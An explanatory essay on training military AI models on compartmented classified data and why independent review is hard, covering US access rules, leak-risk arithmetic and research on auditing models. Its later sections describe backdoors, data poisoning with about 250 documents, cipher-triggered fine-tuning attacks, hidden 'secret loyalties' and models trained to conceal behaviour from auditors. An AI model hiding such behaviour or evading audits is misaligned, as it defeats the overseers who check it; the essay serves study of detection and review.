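# Compartmented Classified Training Data and Independent Review of Military AI Models

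## What is compartmented data, and why train a model on it?

Compartmented data is classified information that a government keeps even from most of its own cleared staff. It is divided into compartments, and an official must individually approve each person who sees the information in one. Intelligence services use compartments to protect their most fragile sources and methods, and armed forces use a similar arrangement for some weapons projects. Both hold large stores of reports, images and recordings, and an AI model might serve them better if engineers trained it on that material. But a model can learn errors or deliberately planted behaviour from its training data. It is therefore sound practice for someone outside the project to check the data, but the secrecy rules exclude nearly everyone able to do so. Most of the public material on the subject is American, so it makes sense to start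 with the American rules.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

The United States sorts classified information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The higher the level, the greater the harm the government expects from a leak. Martin explains in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) that disclosing secret-level information could seriously damage national security.

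A clearance is a finding that the government may trust a person with information up to one of these levels. It is one of three conditions for access under the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012, last amended January 2025), a manual for the American armed forces. The person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and must need the information "to perform a lawful and authorized governmental function", a condition usually called need-to-know. The holder of the information decides whether the person meets this last condition.

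Those three conditions are enough for ordinary classified material, which the department calls collateral. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence on sources, methods or analysis that agencies keep in formal compartments, under policies set by the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. A special access program (SAP) has access limits and safeguards beyond those normal for its classification level, and the department runs its own SAPs under its own directives. For both SCI and SAPs, a person needs a separate approval and must sign a further agreement before being "read in", or formally admitted to the material.

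To see how the rules combine, suppose a naval analyst writes a three-paragraph report about a foreign submarine. The first paragraph gives the date the submarine left harbour, which came from a satellite picture, and is classified secret. The second reports that the shipyard has fitted a quieter propeller. The Americans know this because they are tapping an engineer's telephone, so the paragraph is top secret and belongs to an SCI compartment for that wiretap. The third gives the distance at which a new American torpedo could detect the submarine by sound, and the torpedo program is a SAP.

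A supply clerk with a secret clearance who serves in another ocean is not allowed to read any of this report, because his work does not require the sailing date. An officer with the same clearance who plans patrols near the harbour can read only the sailing date. A submarine specialist with a top secret clearance and access to the wiretap compartment can also read about the propeller, but not the torpedo's range. The torpedo's designers know the range but are not allowed to know how anyone learned about the propeller. A machine-learning engineer with a top secret clearance could judge whether a model trained on such reports works as it should, but she cannot read the propeller or torpedo paragraphs because nobody has approved her for either.

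Access therefore depends on each reader's job and can change from one paragraph to the next. Officials can enforce these divisions in paper files and ordinary databases by removing a paragraph or locking a folder. They can't do the same with a model trained on the whole report, because it doesn't store the paragraphs separately.

### What fine-tuning does with a document

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training sets. In training, a computer gives the model the start of a passage, compares the model's prediction with the words that really follow, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made those words more probable. In symbols, the computer tries to reduce the loss

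L(w) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w),

where w stands for the weights, xₜ for the word (or piece of a word) at position t, and p for the probability that the model gave to it. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w). The gradient ∇L(w) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model with a smaller and more specialised set of data. Before fine-tuning, a model asked about the submarine's propeller can draw only on public writing. After fine-tuning on the invented report and thousands like it, "quieter" is a more probable answer. Even if the engineers then erase the report from every disk, the altered weights remain. The fact about the propeller is spread across a great many weights and mixed with what the model learned from other documents, which makes it hard to find and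 harder to remove.

A model can use a document without being trained on it. In a process called retrieval, software fetches the document and adds it to the user's question, and the model bases its answer on that text. The model's weights don't change, so it retains nothing after the session ends, though the surrounding system may keep a log. The software can also check the user's permissions before it fetches the document.

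Giving a model a document helps it answer the question at hand, provided that the software found the right document. Training can also make the model familiar with a service's jargon, the quirks of a particular sensor, and patterns that appear only across years of reporting. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, a model trained on classified data could give more detailed answers about situations that resemble past events that never became public. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes a Catch-22 in which too much data in an AI tool endangers security and too little makes the tool less useful.

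The danger is greater with training than with reading because language models can memorise passages of their training text and sometimes reproduce them word for word. This happens most readily with passages that occurred many times, though a single appearance can be enough. A model may also reveal the substance of a document in other words. Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions and test it with thousands of prompts, but such tests cannot prove that no untried prompt will produce a passage. It is therefore prudent to treat the weights as no less secret than the most secret material used in training. A model trained on all three paragraphs of the submarine report would be top secret and fall within both the wiretap compartment and the torpedo program, so very few people could use or examine it.

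### The training plan of March 2026

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) was discussing how AI companies might train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the data in a data centre accredited for classified work. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a suitable clearance. The department planned to first measure how well models perform after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

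Some commercial models were already running on classified networks at the time, for instance to analyze targets in Iran. They could process classified information but could not be trained on it. According to The Decoder, earlier training contracts had covered only older computer vision models, which interpret images, and commercially available data. The plan was the first public sign that makers of large language models might train directly on classified data.

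These details come from one official describing talks still in progress, so they may have changed since. As described, the arrangement would mainly keep secrets from the suppliers. It would also reduce quality, because the engineers who know a model best would seldom see its training data. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget mentions any check of the training data by people outside the project.

Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned MIT Technology Review that information could leak within the department. He was less worried about leaks to the public, since only the military would use the trained versions. But if the whole department used one model, Engadget reports him as saying, people could receive information they weren't cleared to see. In the submarine example, the supply clerk asks the model how far away a patrol boat could hear the submarine, and the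 answer reflects the new propeller. He has broken no rule and can't know that the figure relies on a wiretap. If he repeats it in an unprotected email, the source may be lost.

Mehta's point applies more strongly to compartments than to classification levels. A department could run one model for everyone cleared to secret and another for everyone cleared to top secret, and each model would match a group of users. But there are many compartments and their memberships overlap, so a model trained on several is safe only for people who belong to all of them.

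### What runs on the classified networks now

The department has moved quickly to put commercial models on its classified networks. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, many heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The prototypes became the basis of tools that the armed forces now use on classified networks.

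In May 2026, the War Department reached agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The agreements cover networks that the department labels Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, and press accounts disagree about what Level 7 means. Martin writes that both levels go up to secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) applies that limit only to Level 6 and treats Level 7 separately. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a semi-official term. It is therefore unclear from these accounts how far the agreements extend to compartmented material.

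Anthropic was missing from the list. Its model Claude had been among the few language models approved for the department's classified networks, as Fortune (2026) noted. The company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused them, and in February 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. In early October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays reporting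 by the BBC. In November Michael still listed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI among those on the department's networks, according to *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal article republished in Hindustan Times. With several suppliers, a reviewer has to understand several base models, each with its own history.

Press coverage up to late November 2026 yielded no report that training on classified data has begun, but this is weak evidence because officials would have every reason to keep it quiet. The "government-tuned" models that Vincent mentions run on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, so they are not evidence of such training. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that, in a memorandum of 27 October, Michael asked an advisory board to study commercial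 AI and cloud services on classified networks, including how vendors might gain access to customer data there. At least part of the groundwork was therefore still under study more than seven months after the plan came out.

### What makes a review independent

American rules already require each component of the Department of Defense to maintain a self-inspection function. Each activity that handles classified material also has a security manager, who advises its head and can take problems directly to them. These officials work for the organisation they inspect, and their job is to protect the information, not to check whether a model has learned the right things from it.

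Independent review of a model must meet three conditions. First, the reviewer must be able to understand the work, which for a training run means reading the code, judging samples of the data and interpreting test results. Second, the reviewer must not answer to the people who did the work. This rules out even a highly capable colleague whose promotion depends on the project manager. Third, the reviewer must be able to withhold approval, so that the run does not start, or the model does not enter service, until the objection is answered. An expert whose report the manager can ignore is an adviser and does not meet this condition.

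With compartmented training data, these tests conflict with the secrecy rules. No outside scientist or customer will ever try the finished model in public, so a mistake in the data, or an example planted by an enemy (data poisoning), may become apparent only in operations. That makes a second reviewer, a qualified outsider whose approval the project requires, more valuable than usual. The reviewer has to know a good deal about the data to understand the training run, but needs permission to see it from the people whose work is under review. The program office that owns the data has an honest reason to refuse, because every additional reader could leak it. Admitting enough qualified outsiders to check the work properly weakens the protection the compartment exists to provide, but admitting only the office's own staff leaves the project reviewing its own work.

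## Why are qualified second reviewers so few?

Many Americans hold a top secret clearance, and some of them have the skills to review a machine-learning project. Very few of them are allowed to review one that uses data from a particular compartment, because someone in the program must first nominate them and an official must approve them. Policy also requires the program to keep its access list short.

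### Many clearances, long waits

The public counts of clearance holders are old. *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, a Federation of American Scientists note on a report to Congress, reports that 4,249,053 government employees and contractors held a clearance in fiscal 2015. At the start of fiscal 2016, 1.36 million people held a top secret clearance. *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood, 2018) puts the total at just over 4 million at the end of fiscal 2016, down from 5.1 million three years earlier. The number in the Department of Defense has since grown steadily, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which omits four intelligence agencies and includes some people who have left. None of these counts shows how many people have access to a single compartment, and all of them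 need some caution because GAO, Congress's audit office, found significant reliability problems in the data (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

The government clears many people, but each case takes months. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, completed about 142,800 for top secret clearances in fiscal 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). The Performance Accountability Council's report on vetting reforms, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, gives an average of 148 days for high-risk cases, which include top secret, in the first three months of 2026. That is down from 220 days two quarters earlier, but the target is 75 days. The council also reports that pending investigations rose from about 98,000 in January to more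 than 152,000 in the spring.

Such averages have traditionally left out the slowest tenth of cases. When the council counted every case for the spring quarter, the average for high-risk investigations was 82 days instead of 67. Defence contractors' employees can wait longer. ClearanceJobs reports 243 days for a first top secret clearance in industry, including 126 for adjudication, the decision that follows the investigation.

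These delays matter most for university scientists and engineers at commercial AI companies, who often have no clearance. Someone the department has already vetted can transfer within it in about two days, according to the council's supplement. It also estimates that about 80 per cent of new workers can start after a preliminary check, before a final decision. That helps agencies fill jobs but does little for reviewers, since special access programs normally require a final clearance.

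### How a program reads someone in

Suppose the torpedo program from the submarine example needs an outsider to review a training run, and its staff consider the machine-learning engineer with the top secret clearance. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets the basic requirements. She must be an American citizen, hold a final clearance at the right level, and be enrolled in continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks. If she lacked the final clearance or the enrolment, her sponsor would have to write a letter of compelling need, arguing that admitting her anyway is in the department's interest. If a contractor nominated her, she would also need a contract or consultant agreement that authorises access to special access programs.

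A prospective second reviewer cannot nominate herself for access to a special access program. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires the nominator to belong to the same program already and to recommend her on the grounds that she needs to know the information and will contribute. Under the Department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the contribution can be to "program execution or oversight". The rules therefore allow a reviewer to be nominated, but only if someone inside the program is willing to do it.

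The engineer completes a pre-screening questionnaire about matters that might make her a risk. Her nominator writes a program access request that explains why she needs the data. A vetting official checks the papers and her clearance record, and can recommend a closer look but cannot reject her. The program's security officer then reviews her need-to-know and agrees or objects. If she answered "yes" to any item on the questionnaire, the government manager of the program also reviews her need-to-know, and security officers ask counterintelligence staff about current threats.

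An access approval authority makes the decision, and who that is depends on the kind of program. The department intends Joint Force Integration SAPs to be shared widely among the armed forces, and officials can delegate approval for them to the lowest practical level. For Strategic Enabler SAPs, which are more restricted, the authority is the director of a SAP central office (the office that runs such programs for a part of the department), someone on that director's staff, or the program manager. The program manager may therefore decide whether the engineer can enter the program to review the manager's own training run.

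The approving official can refuse a nominated reviewer because she fails the eligibility rules, does not need to know, or poses a particular risk to the program. The official must record the reason. Her nominator may try again with a stronger justification, but the new request goes to the same central office. If a manager is reluctant, the director of the department-wide central office can approve access to any of the department's special access programs, unless the secretary or deputy secretary has withheld that power. But this means taking one reviewer's case to one of the most senior security officials in the department. Inspectors and congressional committees have separate routes to access.

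Once approved, the engineer signs an indoctrination and non-disclosure agreement. She receives the briefing on what the program protects and how to handle it only after she signs. After that, she may face a random polygraph about contacts with foreign intelligence, and the program suspends her access immediately if she refuses. Officials may not grant or deny access based on the polygraph alone, and only the secretary or deputy secretary can make a polygraph a condition of entry. She must also confirm or update her questionnaire every year.

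Even a program willing to admit an engineer as a second reviewer may have no room for her. Central offices can set quotas or create billets, which are numbered places tied to an organisation and a job. Security officers and system administrators fill billets too, and a reservist who also works for a contractor on the same program takes up two. If every billet is full, the office must find another or give the engineer one that a project member would have used.

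Approval for one program also does not carry over to the next. A Joint Force Integration SAP can accept a person's existing access to a similar program as evidence of eligibility if she needs to know the new material and has nothing new to declare. Strategic Enabler SAPs do not accept existing access this way, so even an engineer who has reviewed several of them needs someone inside the next one to nominate her.

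### Umbrellas, compartments and sub-compartments

The Department of Defense arranges its special access programs (SAPs) in three tiers. An umbrella at the top groups related secrets, with compartments below it and sub-compartments below those. Sub-compartments can have further levels. The department distinguishes structural SAPs, which only organise the SAPs beneath them, from content SAPs, which protect the secrets themselves and have no sub-compartments.

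In the submarine example, an umbrella might cover undersea weapons, a compartment within it might cover torpedoes, and a sub-compartment might cover the distance at which the new torpedo can detect a submarine. A person with access at one tier normally has access to everything below it, unless the director of the central office has made an exception. An engineer approved for the torpedo compartment could therefore read about the detection range, but one approved only for the range could not read about a different torpedo's engine.

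A reviewer with access to the whole umbrella could check several training projects without a new approval for each. The department already gives some people even broader access. Each year the deputy secretary approves a list of positions whose holders can see the entire set of SAPs, and the director of the central office can define portfolios that cover many programs. A position for reviewing AI models could in principle receive access in the same way, but each one would add to the small group of people who could expose many programs at once.

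Even with access to every special access program (SAP) under the weapons umbrella, the engineer could not read the paragraph about the submarine's propeller, because that paragraph is in the wiretap compartment, which is not a SAP.

### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a program office fine-tunes a model on 400,000 reports from two compartments. Compartment A has 300 members and compartment B has 12. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the members of each can judge a training pipeline, and that half of those people work outside the project. The expected number of possible reviewers is

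R = N × 0.02 × 0.5,

where N is the number of members. For compartment A, R is 3. For compartment B, it is 0.12.

If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of being both qualified and outside the project, the chance that a compartment of N members has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. That is 95 per cent for A and 11 per cent for B, so about eight in nine compartments of B's size would have nobody suitable. The 2 per cent figure may well be too high for a compartment full of sonar specialists and too low for one run by a signals intelligence agency, but even at 10 per cent, B's expected number of suitable reviewers would rise only from 0.12 to 0.6.

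The model contains material from both compartments, so its reviewer must belong to both. If all 12 members of B also belong to A, the expected number of qualified reviewers remains 0.12. If only four of them do, it falls to 0.04. None of the three possible reviewers in A can review the model unless they are among those four. The number of people who belong to every compartment cannot exceed the membership of the smallest one, and adding a compartment can reduce that number but never increase it.

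Two reviewers could share the work, one reading the reports from compartment A and the other those from compartment B. Each could find mistakes in their own half, but neither could test the finished model freely, because any answer might contain something from the other compartment. They also could not discuss their findings in detail. If a report in A places a submarine at sea on a day when a report in B places it in dock, only a person who can read both will notice. Splitting the model itself by compartment would avoid this difficulty, but it would limit what the model can learn.

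The program office can also read in a qualified outsider as a reviewer. This is the obvious remedy for compartment B, where a suitable person is very unlikely to turn up among the 12 members. The office would object that each new member is another person who might leak.

### Why programs keep their lists short

There are strong reasons for the objection. Under its special access program (SAP) policy, the department creates these programs when the threat to a piece of information is exceptional and ordinary safeguards are not enough, or when a statute requires one. It then limits access to as few people as necessary. Two well-known cases show the damage a single insider with wide access can do.

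Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer responsible for Soviet counterintelligence, a job that let him see the files on nearly all the agency's Soviet sources. In 1985 he began identifying those sources to the KGB for money, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. Ames passed two polygraph examinations while he was spying, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. He could have betrayed only a few sources if his access had been limited to their files.

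Edward Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists many secret documents, some of which revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Federal prosecutors charged him with espionage, and he settled in Russia. Intelligence officials said that foreign targets had changed how they communicated because of the disclosures. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the telephone program, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

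People disagree about whether Snowden's disclosures did more good than harm, and they are also an argument for better outside checks. They matter for access control because his technical work let him reach far more documents than any one analyst would need to read. Staff who assemble training data are in a similar position: an engineer who gathers 400,000 reports into one dataset may have little interest in their contents, but could copy them all. After the disclosures, the NSA began to require a second person for some of its administrators' most sensitive work, judging that in this case involving another person would reduce the risk of a leak.

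### What five more readers would cost

A simple model gives a sense of the risk. Suppose that each member of a compartment has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in any year, and that members act independently. This rate is also invented. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ.

Now suppose the program office adds five people: two reviewers, an assistant who prepares data for them, a security officer and someone to run their computers. The table shows how the risk changes.

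| Compartment | Members | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 300 | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| A, after | 305 | 26.3% | 95.3% |
| B, before | 12 | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| B, after | 17 | 1.7% | 15.6% |

Adding five reviewers hardly matters when 300 people already know a secret, because it is likely to get out within a decade whether or not anyone reviews the model. When only 12 people know, five more raise the yearly risk of a leak by about two-fifths. An officer who has kept a source alive by telling only those 12 would reasonably hesitate to admit reviewers.

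But the yearly risk of a leak rises by about half a percentage point in B and slightly less in A. The two compartments look so different because B starts from a much lower risk. Whether the increase is justified depends on what the reviewers prevent. Suppose that a serious flaw in the model would do as much harm as a leak, that such a flaw has a 2 per cent chance of arising each year, and that the reviewers would catch one flaw in four. They would then reduce the yearly chance of harm from a flaw by 0.5 percentage points, which almost exactly balances the added risk in B. Admitting them would be clearly worthwhile if they caught half of the flaws, but not if a leak would get a source killed and a flaw would only waste a few hours of an analyst's time.

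The model makes simplifying assumptions that could change its answer. It treats everyone as equally likely to leak, although vetting is meant to keep out people who are more likely to. A program could choose reviewers with long, clean records, whose risk might be well below average. But vetting can fail, as it did when Ames passed his polygraphs. The model also assumes that each person's risk is independent, which is doubtful because members of a small team may share a grievance or a badly protected computer.

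It also treats every leak as equally bad. A reviewer who reads 500 reports in a secure facility, on a machine she can't copy from, could leak much less than an engineer who can download all 400,000. The department already allows this kind of partial access. Its SAP policy lets contract auditors, polygraph examiners and inspection teams see what their duties require without a detailed briefing on the program. This doesn't settle whether a few hundred reports are enough to judge a training run.

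Finally, the model treats reviewers only as possible leakers, although they may also deter or catch an insider. The total risk of a leak in B would stay at 1.2 per cent with 17 members only if the five newcomers cut each original member's chance of leaking by 42 per cent, which is a lot to expect from people who mostly examine data and code. In A, a cut of 1.7 per cent would be enough, and a reviewer who sometimes checks the record of who copied which files might achieve it. A reviewer could also catch an insider who plants false reports in the training data without leaking anything, a danger that a shorter membership list reduces but cannot remove.

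## What must a reviewer see to catch a bad change?

A program office that accepts an outside reviewer still has to decide what to show them. It would more readily share test results and training code, which usually reveal less than the classified reports used for training, or let the reviewer query the finished model, than share the reports. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a reviewer who cannot see the training data will miss most well-hidden changes, and that one who can see it will still miss some.

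### Five faults to look for

An enemy who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

Wrong labels are more often an accident. If an analyst mistakes frigates for destroyers, any model trained on her labels will tend to make the same mistake. If she also labelled the test photographs, the test will count that mistake as correct. To catch this, a reviewer has to see the photographs and know enough about ships to tell the two types apart.

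One-sided selection is harder to spot because every item may be genuine and correctly labelled. Suppose an office trains a sonar model only on recordings from calm seas. A reviewer could listen to every recording without noticing that the office left out rough seas. The reviewer may learn more from the code that selected the recordings. Models easily learn false shortcuts from such data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

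Sources can also be unreliable. An informant who invents reports for money may write as convincingly as an honest one. A reviewer needs an informant's track record to tell the two apart, but that record may be the most tightly restricted information in the compartment.

Finally, training data can change whom a model obeys. It may teach the model to accept orders from anyone who uses a certain phrase, or to favour a foreign government when giving advice. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes models that covertly advance a particular actor's interests as having "secret loyalties".

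| Fault | Training data | Training code and records | The model itself | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted examples | Often, if they look odd and the reviewer comes across them | Only who supplied or changed the files | Sometimes, but a hidden trigger may escape | Rarely, unless a test includes the trigger |
| Wrong labels | Yes, if the reviewer knows the subject | Who or what did the labelling | Repeated errors, if the reviewer knows the right answers | Only if someone else labelled the test items |
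| One-sided selection | Partly, since missing items leave no trace | Yes, if the selection rules are there | Poor answers on neglected cases | Only if the results are broken down by case |
| Unreliable sources | Only together with each source's record | Which source supplied what, if the office kept track | Hardly at all | Only if later events proved the reports true or false |
| Instructions that change whom the model obeys | Often, if they are in plain words | Any standing instructions that the office adds | Sometimes, if the reviewer tries rival instructions | Only if the testers tried rival instructions |

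The published experiments described here all study behaviour that researchers planted, so the entries for labels, selection and sources rest mainly on reasoning.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reports an experiment with human auditors. They gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the automated system that rates a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

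Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model through an ordinary interface and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents and used prompts that drew out evidence of the aim. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features a person may be able to recognise.

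This result does not establish that seeing the data helped the reviewers, because the teams that had the data also had the weights, and either might explain their success. Only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. Human auditing games are hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot play again. Later researchers replaced the teams with AI auditors, which can investigate the same model many times without remembering earlier attempts.

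### Giving the auditor one thing at a time

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. Companies that sell language models often let customers fine-tune them, and a malicious customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned eight models using known attacks of this kind and five using harmless data. An AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4 then investigated each model 20 times with a given set of tools and scored its risk from 0 to 10.

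The table shows how many of the attacks the auditor detected when the researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless models. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen attacked model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 if the auditor were guessing.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected | Ranking score |
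|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| A fixed set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| The data and questions | 20.3% | 0.79 |
| The data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All of these, with summaries of the whole dataset and a programming tool | 56.2% | 0.81 |

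Free questioning revealed almost nothing by itself because several of the altered models misbehaved only when a question took a particular form. One gave dangerous answers only to questions written in a cipher. An auditor with the training data read three examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both models a dangerous question. The original model could not interpret the question, but the altered one answered it. An auditor without the data would have had no reason to try that cipher.

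The detection rates are less precise than they look. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. One more or one fewer can greatly change the detection rate. Without the programming tool, for example, the full set detected only 4.2 per cent of attacks. The ranking score is steadier, and by that score the data alone did better than most of the combinations.

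The effort put into an audit also matters. When Egler and colleagues had ten auditors examine a model and an eleventh weigh their findings, detection with the data and questions rose from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent, with no false alarms. These auditors had no more access than a single auditor would have had. A program that admits one reviewer for an afternoon may therefore gain little from giving that reviewer full access.

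Even with the data, one attack was hard to find. Only 1 per cent of its examples were malicious, and the auditor tended to miss them until another model had summarised the entire dataset. All the attacks were meant to make a model answer harmful requests. A spy who wanted an intelligence model to overlook one type of ship would leave different traces, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

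### How far questioning the model can go

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested what an auditor can find without seeing any training data. They built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right.

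The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many fragments of text, had the suspect model continue them, and returned all the results. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did less well. They helped somewhat with the easiest models but made the investigator slightly worse on models that had been trained not to confess in ways that were harder to overcome, partly because misleading results distracted it.

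These rates cannot be compared directly with those in the table. Every model in *AuditBench* had something wrong with it, so the investigator could not raise a false alarm about a harmless one, and it had ten guesses. Even so, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from written descriptions were fairly easy to catch. When models had learned it from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A reviewer who has not seen the data is unlikely to know which kind of model they have.

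A program office that offers reviewers only the model may still expose its training data. Some of the models gave nothing but praise to staff of the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator seldom noticed this in conversation. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, identifying the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because it drew out part of what the model had been trained on: the model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic, much like those in its training data. With a model trained on wiretap reports, the same tool might draw out the reports.

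### What TrojAI found

American intelligence agencies have studied for years how to inspect a model without its training data. Their research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI program in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models, because organisations often cannot see how the models they acquire were trained. Evaluators prepared collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart.

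Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the analyst has other models for comparison. The signs of a backdoor fade as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it needs a lot of computing. Large language models have so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete.

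Success in the competition could also be misleading. In a round on large language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the best software from each of four teams perfectly separated the clean models from the backdoored ones. Evaluators then ran the same software on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case it did roughly as well as guessing. The sample was small, and weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on smaller question-answering models. But an unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

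False alarms were a persistent problem for backdoor-detection software. Clean models can pick up accidental weaknesses, such as associating cows with grass, that look much like deliberate backdoors. This is partly useful to a reviewer, since the same software may also find honest mistakes. But the reviewer could not tell from the weights alone whether someone had planted the weakness or it came from carelessly chosen training images.

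Nobody can yet be sure of completely removing a backdoor, even after finding it. The report also does not show how well detection works on the largest systems, because the program did little or no work on models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

One experiment in the program suggests that the weights are more useful to someone who also has the training data. Researchers who already knew a model's trigger compared its internal activity with and without the trigger, and used the comparison to build a simple detector that recognised when the backdoor was active, with an average ranking score of 0.935. A reviewer looking for an unknown trigger starts without examples of it, but might find them in the planted material in the training data.

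### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were generally trained on more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

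The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

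The result has limits. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and a subtler one, such as misreporting one shipyard's output, might take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Many commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

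Still, a reviewer who can read only a sample could easily miss a small number of bad documents in a large collection. If 250 planted reports were enough to corrupt a model fine-tuned on 400,000, a random sample of 500 would have about a 27 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

### When reading everything is not enough

Some harmful data looks innocent however closely a person reads it. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning in a paper of the same name. They told one model to be obsessed with a particular animal, had it produce sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The numbers never mentioned the animal, yet the second model sometimes acquired the same obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) connects the effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning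 that needs relatively little compute. It reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model called Qwen.

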